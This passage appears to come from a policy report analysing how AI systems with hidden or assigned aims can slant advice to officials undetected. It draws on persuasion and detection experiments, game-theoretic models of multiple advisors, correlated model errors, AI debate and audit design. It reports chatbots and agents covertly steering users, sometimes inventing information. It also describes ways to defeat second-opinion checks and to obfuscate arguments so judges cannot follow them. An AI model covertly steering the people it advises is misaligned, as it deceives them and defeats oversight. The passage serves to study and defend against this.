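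These advisors were cruder than the battery memo. One of the bad options in each financial decision was a product that did not exist, and the advisor with tactics sometimes made up information. Someone spending real money could have looked the product up. *KI kann Finanzentscheidungen massiv beeinflussen*, an article on the regional news site inFranken, describes a larger experiment from Bayreuth in which 3,700 people chose between investment funds. It also found that AI could steer people to the worse fund, though AI advice could improve their choices too.

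### What it is worth to notice nothing

Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that a system is slanted, reads its advice carefully and sees nothing wrong. If honest advice never arouses suspicion and 77.7% of people miss the slant, as with the openly persuasive book chatbot, Bayes's rule puts the chance of slant at 0.777 / (0.777 + 1), or 44%. The same calculation for the other experiments gives:

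| Slanted advisor | People who noticed | Chance of slant after noticing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advisor with hidden objective and tactics | 28.9% | 42% |
| Book chatbot told to persuade | 22.3% | 44% |
| Book chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 14.6% | 46% |
| Financial advisor with hidden objective | 13.2% | 46% |
| Emotional advisor with hidden objective | 8.1% | 48% |
| Claude Code with assigned leans | 0% | 50% |

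These figures overstate how well people detect slanted advice, because people sometimes suspect honest advice too. This makes the absence of suspicion even less informative. A careful official who finds nothing wrong with a memo should be almost as worried as before reading it.

People do about as badly at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of about 200 documents on experiments in which people judged, without special aids or training, whether someone was lying. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. If half of all statements are lies, about 46% of those that people judge truthful are lies, which is close to the figures in the table.

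Those studies are only loosely comparable to slanted AI advice. The people in them judged falsehoods, often while seeing and hearing the speaker, whereas a slanted memo may contain no falsehoods. Slant could therefore be harder to spot than a lie, but an official can reread a memo and check it against other documents.

### Labels and warnings

Labels could spare people from having to spot slanted advice themselves, but the results so far are discouraging. In the book experiment, one group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and then saw "Sponsored" beside each promoted book. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% without the label.

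That 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but labels may still have an effect. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a plausible range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Even a fall of 12 points would leave nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book.

Detection accuracy was only 35.1% in this group, even though the sponsored books were labeled. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected a book's label with bias in the model's advice. Readers who see "Sponsored" beside a title know that someone paid for the placement, but they may not realize that the friendly paragraph about why the book suits their taste is part of the same advertisement. Other participants may have understood this and not minded, which is reasonable with novels. If so, the low detection scores partly reflect how people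 interpret the word "bias".

Warnings also failed in an experiment on autocomplete, the feature that suggests a writer's next words. Some of the more than 2,500 participants wrote essays on issues such as the death penalty and fracking with a tool that favored one side. Their opinions moved toward that side without their noticing, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Telling people about the bias beforehand did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not undo it. The study appeared in *Science Advances* (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). An official who uses an AI system only to help write a submission, and never for advice, might still absorb its slant.

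Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisors who had seen it up close. Some advisors earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The people they advised discounted the suggestions more heavily, but not by enough, and their own estimates rose from about $17 to about $18. The advisors may have felt freer to exaggerate after giving fair warning, or they may have expected the discount and tried to offset it.

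The book experiment could not have shown this kind of backfire, because the researchers gave the model the same instruction to persuade with and without labels. If labels lowered a real sponsor's result by six points, the sponsor could tell the model to push harder.

An official can correct for slant only if they know its direction, and preferably its size. A "Sponsored" label shows the direction, but the standard notice that an AI system may be biased or make mistakes shows neither. The most an official can do with that notice is trust all AI advice a little less, including the honest advice.

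### Whether expertise helps

The analysts in Anthropic's trial were professionals, but they still followed the coin flips. In an older experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the false prices influenced their valuations as much as they influenced undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted that the asking price had affected them, while the agents largely denied it, saying they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgment.

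Experience may therefore make people better at explaining a decision without making them better at noticing what influenced it. This is a problem for ministries because they judge analysts partly by how well they explain their decisions.

The same article describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the assistance. Six people is a very small group, and the software was fallible rather than slanted. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the best experts are the safest to pair with an AI system.

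Experts can also give AI advice too little weight. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish family doctors assessed the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis changed their assessments less than an equally informative rapid test did. Doctors like these would be harder to mislead with a slanted AI system because they give AI advice less weight, not because they detect slant. For the same reason, they would gain less from an honest system.

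In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no sign that people deferred to an algorithm's prediction more than to the same prediction from a human expert. In the second study, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, but the civil servants in the third did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate parents who claimed childcare benefits, had made the civil servants more cautious.

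If that explanation is right, a vivid public failure may alert officials to bias when a printed warning does not. But the Dutch scandal would have alerted them to only one well-known kind of bias, and it would not make someone look for missing evaluations of a battery subsidy. The study also did not give officials an advisor with a hidden aim.

### Advice that changed nothing

AI advice does not always change people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, each participant discussed the choice with ChatGPT, with another participant or with nobody. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, differences small enough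 to be due to chance. Yet participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors.

So people can admire an advisor without following its advice. But the study doesn't show that they would resist slanted advice, because nobody had given ChatGPT a side to favour. When it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. When asked directly how it would divide the prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it adapted to the user instead, which an advisor with a hidden aim would have less reason to do.

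Real stakes alone probably don't explain the result, because the book experiment also had real consequences, though smaller ones. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice that promoted dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI.

A more likely explanation is that people already have a view about what to do with their own money. The answers participants gave before the conversation strongly predicted their final ones. Few people have a firm view on whether to weight farms equally or by production. If this explanation is right, a minister with long-held opinions on nuclear power would be hard to sway on it, but much easier to sway on how to measure the jobs from a battery subsidy. Having a view is only a partial defence, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial often gave up positions they had already taken.

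In the donation study, participants who saw their advisor as agreeing with them tended to see it as less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisors. A slanted system that agreed with its user on other points might attract less suspicion, although a correlation can't establish that.

### Officials with staff, time and opponents

The people in the slant experiments worked alone, and nobody argued the other side. A minister who wants to extend the battery subsidy has to get past a finance ministry that wants the money back, an opposition party, and industries that want the subsidy for themselves. Any of them might know about the two missing evaluations. This is the strongest reason to think governments would do better than the experiments suggest, because Anthropic's agent gained its influence by presenting one side to people who rarely heard the other.

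Opponents can contest only what they can see. They will attack the recommendation, and perhaps the job figures, but they are unlikely to learn that an AI agent advised the analyst on which measure of jobs to use. Their scrutiny also offers the least protection on urgent or secret matters, where few people see the advice before the decision.

More time would help if officials spent it considering the alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view before giving their own. KIberblick suggests that users write down which way they lean before they prompt the system. Both ideas are inexpensive and address what went wrong in the trial, but the trial tested neither. They also work only when users recognise that they are making a choice, and they require expert attention, which is scarce in ministries.

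Staff can make the problem worse. A minister often receives a memo from an analyst who used the AI system, so the slanted advice comes under a trusted colleague's name. If analysts behave like the participants in Anthropic's trial, most will defend the AI's arguments as their own and not mention the AI. A minister who asks whether the analyst agrees with the memo will get a sincere yes. It would be more useful to ask which other options the analyst considered and who first suggested the one in the memo.

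Having many staff does offer one advantage, because an office can count how many of them suspect bias. In the book experiment, about 22% of people noticed bias in the openly persuasive chatbot. The published figures imply that about 10% also reported bias in the one that described books neutrally. If ten officials used the persuasive chatbot and judged it independently, at least one would suspect it 92% of the time. But at least one of the ten would also suspect the neutral chatbot 65% of the time, so a single complaint is weak evidence of bias.

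If an office with 100 users would normally expect 10 complaints, 22 would be hard to attribute to chance. Only 14.6% of people suspected the chatbot that hid its intent, and distinguishing that rate from 10% would take several hundred users of each system. A department-wide chatbot has that many users, and the department could ask them all the same question about bias every month. But a battery memo may have only five readers, who discuss it with one another and so don't judge it independently.

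## Consulting several advisors

An official who doubts the battery memo can ask a second AI system the same question within a minute. In theory, the value of the second answer depends largely on whether the two systems are slanted the same way.

### Two advisors who want the same thing

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second advisor to Crawford and Sobel's model. Both advisors know the right amount to spend, everyone knows both biases, and the second advisor hears the first before speaking. Suppose that one advisor wants to spend €2.5 million more than the right amount on battery factories and the other wants €11.1 million more:

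| Whom the official consults | Official's loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the less biased advisor | 0.0083 | €9.1 million |
| Only the more biased advisor | 0.0332 | €18.2 million |
| Both, neither knowing about the other | 0.0081 | €9.0 million |
| Both, each knowing about the other | 0.0247 | €15.7 million |

The last row describes the best equilibrium in which both advisors' messages affect spending. On its own, the less biased advisor can tell the official whether the right amount is below €10 million, between €10 million and €30 million, between €30 million and €60 million, or above €60 million. When the more biased advisor's message also affects spending, the top boundary falls from €60 million to €34 million, so the official can no longer tell €40 million from €90 million.

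Krishna and Morgan prove that adding an advisor who is biased in the same direction as the current one, and at least as strongly, never adds information, at least in equilibria where spending does not fall as the right amount rises. Asking such an advisor is harmless only if the official ignores the answer.

Asking both advisors separately and at the same time looks more promising, because the official can act on the lower of the two figures, so an advisor who exaggerates alone achieves nothing. The official loses this protection by pasting the first system's memo into the second and asking for comments. The first advisor can then exaggerate slightly, because the second does better by going along than by correcting it.

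Separate questioning is fragile too. Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (1999) points out that two advisors who talk beforehand can agree to exaggerate, since neither loses by it. Separate questioning also fails if advisors make even rare mistakes. A gap between the two figures might then reflect an honest error, so the official has reason to give the higher figure some weight, and advisors again gain by exaggerating.

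### An advisor on the other side

Advisors with opposite biases can keep each other honest. Suppose the right amount is €40 million. The finance ministry's advisor, who wants to spend less, speaks first. The industry's advisor, who wants €44 million, speaks second. The official follows the finance advisor's figure unless the industry's advisor replies with one at least €8 million higher, and then follows that one instead.

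If the finance ministry's advisor, who speaks first, truthfully says €40 million, the lowest possible reply is €48 million. Both figures are €4 million from the €44 million the industry wants, so the industry's advisor lets the first figure stand. If the finance ministry's advisor says €38 million instead, the industry's advisor can reply with €46 million, which is only €2 million from what the industry wants. Spending then rises to €46 million, so the finance ministry's advisor would have done better to tell the truth.

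The official learns the exact amount whenever it is below €92 million. Above that, a reply €8 million higher is not possible, so the official spends €96 million. The typical error is about €0.7 million, compared with €11.5 million when the industry's advisor speaks alone. This result holds however biased the finance ministry's advisor is. But if both biases are €50 million or more, neither advisor reveals anything. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with rebuttals can reveal the full truth.

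The €8 million threshold is twice the industry's bias, so the official has to know that bias to set it. A wrong estimate does limited harm, though. If the industry really wants €6 million extra rather than €4 million, the first advisor has to concede €42 million to prevent a reply, and the official overspends by €2 million.

These results depend on the rules of the game. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a second expert can help even if they are as biased as the first or more so, and the decision maker prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones.

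They also depend on both advisors knowing the same facts. Suppose the right budget is the number of factories that need support multiplied by the support each one needs, and each advisor knows only one of these numbers. An advisor who exaggerates the number of factories can't tell how much this will add to spending, because that depends on the other advisor's report. The more precise the other report is, the more the effect varies and the greater the risk of overshooting. McGee and Yang (2011), in *Cheap Talk with Two Senders and Complementary Information*, show that each advisor reveals more when the other does. If each bias is a fixed amount, only its size matters, not its direction. So two AI systems that search different databases could be worth consulting even if both favoured the subsidy.

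### Asking each advisor about the other's subject

Most policy decisions involve more than one question. Suppose the official must set both the battery budget and a fire-safety standard for the factories. The battery makers' advisor wants a larger budget but agrees with the official about safety. An advisor from a firm that sells fire-safety equipment wants a stricter standard but has no stake in the budget.

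The official can ask the battery makers about safety and the equipment firm about the budget, and ignore everything else they say. Each report then affects only the question on which its sender wants the right answer, so both advisors tell the truth, however large their biases are. Battaglini (2002) proved that full revelation is almost always possible with several advisors and several questions.

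Lobbyists tend to volunteer information on the subjects they care about, where they are least credible. Battaglini gives the example of the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives, in which supporters of tighter rules presented evidence on health and the environment, while opponents talked about jobs in the car industry.

The method can also work when both advisors have a stake in both questions. Suppose the battery makers want €4 million more in the budget and a safety standard that costs factories €1 million less. Pairing each extra €1 million in the budget with safety rules that cost factories €4 million more brings the battery makers no closer to what they want. The official can therefore trust their advice on how far to change the two together in that ratio, and can find a similar combination for the equipment firm.

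The method fails if the two advisors' biases point in the same direction or in opposite directions. If both advisors care only about a larger budget, the official can trust both about safety but neither about money. The same problem arises if one wants only a larger budget and the other only a smaller one, although the official could then use the rule about replies described above.

Biases that nearly line up are almost as bad once reports contain ordinary errors. The official is then asking two nearly identical questions and has to work out the budget and the standard from the small difference between the answers. If each report is typically off by €1 million, simple geometry gives the combined error:

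| Angle between the two biases | Combined error |
|---|---|
| 90° | €1.4 million |
| 30° | €2.8 million |
| 10° | €8.1 million |
| 5° | €16.2 million |

Battaglini proves that the method still works when, on rare occasions, an advisor observes the wrong state. The proof assumes that no combination of budget and standard is ruled out in advance, so any pair of reports describes a possible state and the official never needs a rule for punishing contradictions.

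With the squared losses used here, the method also works when the advisors can talk secretly. Both could gain if each lied in the other's favour, but each lie hurts the advisor who tells it, so neither would keep the bargain. This protection disappears if one company controls both advisors, because the company gains overall when both lie. Two AI products from the same supplier could be in that position.

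In laboratory experiments, groups usually convey less information than theory allows. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication With Multiple Senders*, studied a setting where two senders could in principle reveal everything. The senders did reveal everything under some conditions, but they usually conveyed only part of the information. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2019), Battaglini, Lai, Lim and Wang had two biased committee members advise a legislature. Their advice improved the legislature's decisions but conveyed less information when their biases were more extreme.

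### Paid advocates and loyal advisors

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to consult two biased analysts instead of one neutral one. Suppose a ministry is considering a subsidy and rewards an analyst when new evidence changes its decision. Strong evidence for or against the subsidy would change the decision, but finding both might leave it where it was. An analyst who has found evidence for one side therefore has little reason to look for evidence for the other. If the ministry uses an advocate for each side instead, each has a reason to search for evidence for its own side.

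Each advocate will hide evidence that hurts its case but cannot forge evidence, and its opponent will look for whatever it hides. An advocate against the battery subsidy would have had a strong reason to find the two missing evaluations. With AI, an official can easily arrange this by instructing one system to argue for the subsidy and another to argue against it.

Political leaders often face a different choice, between a loyal advisor who knows less and an expert whose goals differ from the leader's. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models this choice. The leader and both advisors each see one signal, "high" or "low". If the right budget is €70 million out of a possible €100 million, the leader's and the expert's signals each have a 70% chance of being "high". The loyal advisor's signal is generated the same way but is then sometimes switched to the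 opposite value.

Suppose the loyal advisor's signal is flipped 20% of the time, the loyal advisor has almost no bias, and consulting people costs very little. Their condition for honest reporting then implies:

| Expert's bias | Whom the leader should consult | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €11.7 million | Both | €19.7 million |
| €11.7 million to €12.5 million | Only the expert | €20.4 million |
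| Above €12.5 million | Only the loyal advisor | €22.6 million |

In the middle row, surprisingly, the leader drops the loyal advisor as the expert becomes less trustworthy. When the expert is the only advisor, falsely reporting "high" instead of "low" raises spending by €25 million. An expert who wants less than €12.5 million extra would rather tell the truth than overshoot by that much. With a second advisor, the leader relies less on the expert, and the same lie raises spending by only €22 million to €25 million, so a smaller bias is enough to make lying attractive.

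The middle range is narrow here because the loyal advisor knows little. It would widen to between €10 million and €12.5 million if the loyal advisor were almost as well informed as the expert. Migrow and colleagues find similar reversals when the loyal advisor's information overlaps with the leader's own. They also find that a leader who becomes more confident that the expert is aligned may go back to consulting both advisors.

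A ministry that adds an in-house AI system to check an outside consultant could therefore make the consultant less candid. Exaggerating is safer for consultants who know their advice will carry less weight, as it was for the advisor facing a well-informed official. This applies only to consultants who understand how the ministry will combine their advice with the AI system's.

### Competition between models with different aims

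An official might be able to get honest advice from rival AI developers even if none of them shares the official's aims. Collina and colleagues show that a user can do nearly as well with several misaligned models as with one aligned model, provided some weighted average of the developers' aims is close to the user's own. In their example, drug companies sponsor AI models that advise doctors. Each model favours its sponsor's drugs, but the biases cancel out when averaged, leaving the aim of treating patients well.

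Suppose an official gives equal weight to creating jobs and saving money:

| | Weight on jobs | Weight on savings |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 50% | 50% |
| Developer A | 80% | 20% |
| Developer B | 30% | 70% |

A mix of 40% of A's aims and 60% of B's matches the official's aims (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%), although neither developer shares them alone. If either developer replaced its model with an honest one, the official would learn the best action, so the outcome would be the same whichever developer switched. In equilibrium, neither developer can gain by switching. The official's gain from a switch equals 40% of A's gain plus 60% of B's, so the official can't gain either and must already be doing as well as with an honest model. This holds even if the official doesn't know the 40% and 60% weights.

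If developer C, which puts 60% on jobs, replaces B, no mix of A's 80% and C's 60% gives the official's 50%. Suppose extending the battery subsidy would score 0.5 on jobs and 0 on savings, while ending it would score 0 on jobs and 0.6 on savings. The official would end it, by 0.30 to 0.25. Both developers would extend it, A by 0.40 to 0.12 and C by 0.30 to 0.24. Neither gains by revealing the evidence against extension, and neither would any of ten more developers that put at least 60% on jobs.

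The theorem still limits the official's loss. If the best mix of the advisors' aims is always within ε of the official's valuation, on a scale from 0 to 1, the official does at most 2ε worse than with an aligned model. With A and C, ε is 0.1, so the theorem only rules out losses above 0.2. Only 0.05 is at stake in the subsidy decision, so the guarantee doesn't protect the official here.

The result also requires that one honest model could tell the official everything needed to choose well. The official must know how each model answers, draw the right conclusions and use all the models well. The developers must have settled into an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues call the analysis "highly stylized" and relax some of these requirements in a version where the user chooses imperfectly.

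In another version, which is more like government procurement, the user tests all the models and uses only the one that gives the best results on average. A developer whose rivals are slanted can then always win the contract by offering an honest model. If the developers' aims span the user's, at least one of them will want to do so. This works only if the user can measure the models' true value over all the cases that will come up. A trial would miss a slant that appeared only on battery subsidies or only after the contract was signed.

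Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can come closer to a person's aims than any single model. They created 100 versions of one language model by varying the wording of its prompt, then had each version judge ethical scenarios and rate films. The best weighted mix had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single version on ethics and at least 71% lower on films. A simple average of the versions did worse than the best single version on films. In a separate test with nine language models, a weighted mix also matched people's survey answers more closely than any single model did.

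These tests support the idea that aims can be spanned, but they are weak evidence about rival companies' models. The 100 versions came from one model and differed mostly by accident. The researchers also used the correct answers to choose the weights, but an official who averages several models' recommendations on the battery subsidy cannot find those weights.

### How independent AI systems are

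Agreement between advisors is persuasive when the advisors reach their conclusions separately. One favourable memo from the honest advisor described earlier raises the official's belief from 50% to 80%. Three favourable memos from independent advisors raise it to 98%. If all three advisors repeat one source, it rises only to 80%. If they repeat a common source half the time and judge independently otherwise, it rises to 86%.

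AI systems appear to be far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions and judged job applicants. They looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
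|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally tempting, which is rarely true. People who share a misconception also make the same mistakes, so some of the agreement probably comes from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common.

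But the models' origins also mattered. On the Hugging Face data, the agreement rate was about seven percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and about eight points higher when they had the same basic design. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. The models are now old, but this pattern gives no reason to expect today's better models to be more independent of one another.

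Models sold under different brand names may also be very similar. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A ministry that bought one model as a second opinion on the other would have gained little independent advice.

Shared errors can also build up across many decisions. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. About 20% of applicants were rejected by every employer, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had picked independently at random.

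The study examined errors on questions with known answers, not policy preferences. But the same causes could give models a common lean. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and some train one model on the output of another, a practice called distillation. This could pass a lean from the original model to several others without their developers noticing. All eight models in the CSIS tests described earlier recommended escalation more readily when advising Western countries, so a foreign ministry that consulted all of them would have found that they agreed.

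Shared biases undermine each of the theories above. Advisors biased the same way do not correct each other, and adding copies of one model doesn't widen the range of aims among the advisors. Using two products built on one supplier's model is worse still, because a hidden change to that model can bias both at once.

Using a second model to grade the first has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. The effect was larger when the judge and the model it graded came from the same company.

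Disagreements between advisors are more useful than agreements for detecting slant. If the honest and slanted advisors described earlier judge the same cases independently, they disagree in about 40% of them. The slanted advisor favours extension in about 85% of those disagreements, whereas two equally honest advisors would each favour it in half of theirs. An auditor could usually detect this difference from about 40 cases, without learning which subsidies worked.

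The comparison can't show which of the two systems is slanted, because an honest advisor paired with one slanted against subsidies could produce the same pattern. But it gives the official a list of cases where the systems diverge, and checking those is more likely to turn up missing evaluations than checking cases picked at random. The list won't help if both systems are slanted equally toward batteries.

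### AI systems that debate each other

An official whose AI systems tend to agree can assign them opposite sides. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems take turns arguing about a question before a human, who picks the winner. They hoped that honesty would be the best strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" (quoted in Collina and colleagues). Debate gives the two systems opposing biases by design, and Krishna and Morgan found that a second advisor helps when biases are opposed.

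In some experiments, debate between AI models has made human judges much more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models argue about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisors than after hearing one.

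The gains depend on the task. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), weaker models acting as judges did better with debate than with advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, but on other tasks this second comparison gave mixed results.

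The story experiments resemble the battery memo in that the debaters know something the judge does not. But those debaters could quote from a text that settled the question, and a ministry often has no such text. Two copies of one model can also argue opposite sides while both overlook the same evaluations. Debate is therefore better at revealing evidence that one side chose to leave out than evidence that neither side found.

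A dishonest advocate can also build an argument so complicated that an honest opponent cannot find the flaw in the time available. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes debate rules to prevent this. The results are mathematical, and it is not yet clear how well such rules work on something like a subsidy decision.

### Advisors who expect a second opinion

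When officials check advice with a popular chatbot, a biased advisor can exploit this by asking the same chatbot first. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor who can predict what a decision maker's AI assistant will recommend and adjusts their advice to cancel out that recommendation.

Suppose the right battery budget is €40 million, which is also the official's own first estimate. The advisor wants €44 million. The official gives equal weight to every available figure, including that first estimate. The AI assistant, if the official consults it, correctly recommends €40 million. The advisor's best figure depends on how likely this is:

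| Chance that the official consults the AI | Advisor's figure | Spending without the AI | Spending with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €48.0 million | €44.0 million | – |
| 50% | €49.2 million | €44.6 million | €43.1 million |
| 100% | €52.0 million | – | €44.0 million |

An official who always consults the AI assistant still spends exactly what the advisor wants, even though the assistant is always right, because the advisor exaggerates more to compensate.

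An advisor who doesn't know whether the official will check cannot hit its target in both cases. In this example, its expected loss is greatest when the official checks 60% of the time. The uncertainty hurts the advisor more than it helps the official. When a check is 50% likely, the official's typical error is still €3.9 million, compared with €4 million when the advisor knows whether the official will check.

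A less predictable assistant also makes the advisor's task harder, because the advisor can cancel only the part of the assistant's answer that it can predict. But choosing an assistant at random just adds noise to the official's decision. The official gains if the unpredictable part contains real information, for instance because the assistant searches evaluations that the advisor has not seen.

The tactic works so well mainly because the official in this model takes every figure at face value. An official who expected it could look at the gap between the two figures, which averaging hides. In the example, the gap grows from €8 million to €12 million when the advisor expects a check, so the attempt to cancel out the second opinion also makes the disagreement easier to see.

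People seem to average the advice they receive with their own judgment. Liu and Sinchaisri asked 69 participants in a university course to play city managers who forecast quantities such as applications for a grant programme. When participants saw recommendations from both an official AI system and a personal one, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first guess, 0.37 to the official system and 0.28 to the personal one in their final forecasts. With those weights, an advisor in the official system's place could cancel each €1 million change in the personal AI's figure by shifting its own figure about €0.76 million the other way.

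In part of the experiment, the official system did something similar for a good purpose. Its recommendation was off by the same amount as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction, so that the two errors would cancel. Participants' average error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it. The difference was too imprecise to rule out chance, and the experiment did not test an advisor that was trying to mislead.

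It also showed that people often go without a second opinion when getting one takes a little effort. When participants had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's advice, they obtained it in 51% of rounds. With ten-character codes, the figure was 25%, partly because many ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants did not obtain the advice in any of the ten rounds that required a code. The tasks came in a fixed order, so the codes may not explain the whole decline.

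A deployer could cancel out a second opinion on a written memo by anticipating its objections, though this would take more than inflating a number. It could ask the popular chatbots about battery subsidies, see which objections they raise, and instruct its own system to answer them in advance. An official who then checked the memo with one of those chatbots would find the chatbot's main objections already answered. There is no evidence that anyone has done this to a government, but it would require only access to the same chatbots that officials use.

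## Paying to check advice

An official who doubts the battery memo can pay someone to redo it. An economist with two weeks and access to the evaluations would probably find the two that the memo omits. Verification cost is the money, time and expert attention that such a check takes, and few offices have enough of these to check every memo this way.

### Which claims to check

Economists first worked out which claims investors, insurers and tax collectors should check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a firm whose profits outsiders can learn only through a costly audit. The firm and its investor agree in advance when an audit will happen and who will pay what. Their best agreement looks like an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed sum, and nobody examines its books unless it says it can't pay. A firm gains nothing by pretending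 to have done well, so auditing reports of good results would waste money.

An advisor who wants the battery subsidy extended gains nothing by falsely recommending its end, so the official needs to check only the memos that favour extension. If the official doesn't know which way the advice might be slanted, they need to check both kinds of memo.

Townsend also showed that checking suspicious reports at random can be better than always checking them. If a firm that falsely reports low earnings is certain to be audited and lose everything, the threat is stronger than necessary. Auditing slightly fewer of these reports still makes lying unprofitable and costs less.

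Border and Sobel (1987) developed random auditing further in *Samurai Accountant*, which considers how to collect payments from people without knowing their wealth. In the most efficient scheme, the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and the highest report never triggers one. In one example with three levels of wealth, the best scheme audits 60% of the lowest reports, 20% of the middle ones and none of the highest. People found honest in an audit get a rebate, so honest people prefer to be audited. A ministry could copy this by giving a supplier better terms whenever its advice passes a full check.

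### How often to check

Suppose an advisor gains g from a slanted memo that nobody catches. If the office catches the slant, the advisor loses that gain and pays a penalty P. The office audits a share a of all memos, and an audit finds slant that is there with probability d. The office therefore catches a slanted memo with probability a × d, and the advisor's expected return from slanting is

(1 − ad) × g − ad × P

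Honest advice returns zero. Slant stops paying once the expression above is zero or less, which means

a × d ≥ g/(g + P)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the right-hand side is 10%. If an audit finds slant half the time, the office has to audit 20% of memos. The rate rises quickly as audits get worse at finding slant:

| Chance that an audit finds the slant | Share of memos to audit |
|---|---|
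| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 5% | No rate is enough |

In the last row, the office could audit everything and slant would still pay unless the penalty were at least 19 times the gain.

The audit rate should also rise with the stakes. If audits find half of all slant and the penalty stays at 9, deterring an advisor who gains 4 from slanting a memo takes a 62% chance of an audit. An advisor who gains 9 would have to be audited every time, and above 9 even that would not deter slant.

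A very large penalty could make audits almost unnecessary, because even a tiny chance of incurring it would deter lying. Border and Sobel rule this out by assuming that nobody can pay more than they have. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) examines what happens when the penalty is small or absent. Its example is a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some of them. With no penalty beyond losing the claimed grade, fully accurate and honest grading requires the teacher to retest everyone who claims more than zero.

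The teacher can save on retests by giving everyone a minimum grade. A ministry handing out money could save on checks in the same way. Suppose factories apply for up to €100 million each, and the ministry can refuse false claims but not fine anyone. It would have to check every application. If it instead gave each applicant at least €20 million without checking, it would need to check only 75% of the claims for €80 million, because a liar could then expect €20 million on average, the same as an honest applicant would get. But some factories would get more than they should.

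Auditing more than the deterrence condition requires can do harm, because audits sometimes accuse honest advisors. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), a lender or school decides how much to verify, and total welfare is highest at the lowest level of auditing that stops the cheating. If audits wrongly find slant in 5% of the honest memos they check, an honest advisor at the 20% audit rate loses an average of 0.09 per memo to mistaken penalties. Doubling the rate would double that loss without deterring any more slant.

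A would-be cheat cares only about the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, so an institution can choose rare audits with severe penalties or frequent audits with mild ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm prefers to rely on severe penalties if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm prefers to rely on detection. The planner's approach is better for AI advice, because honest disagreement looks so much like slant.

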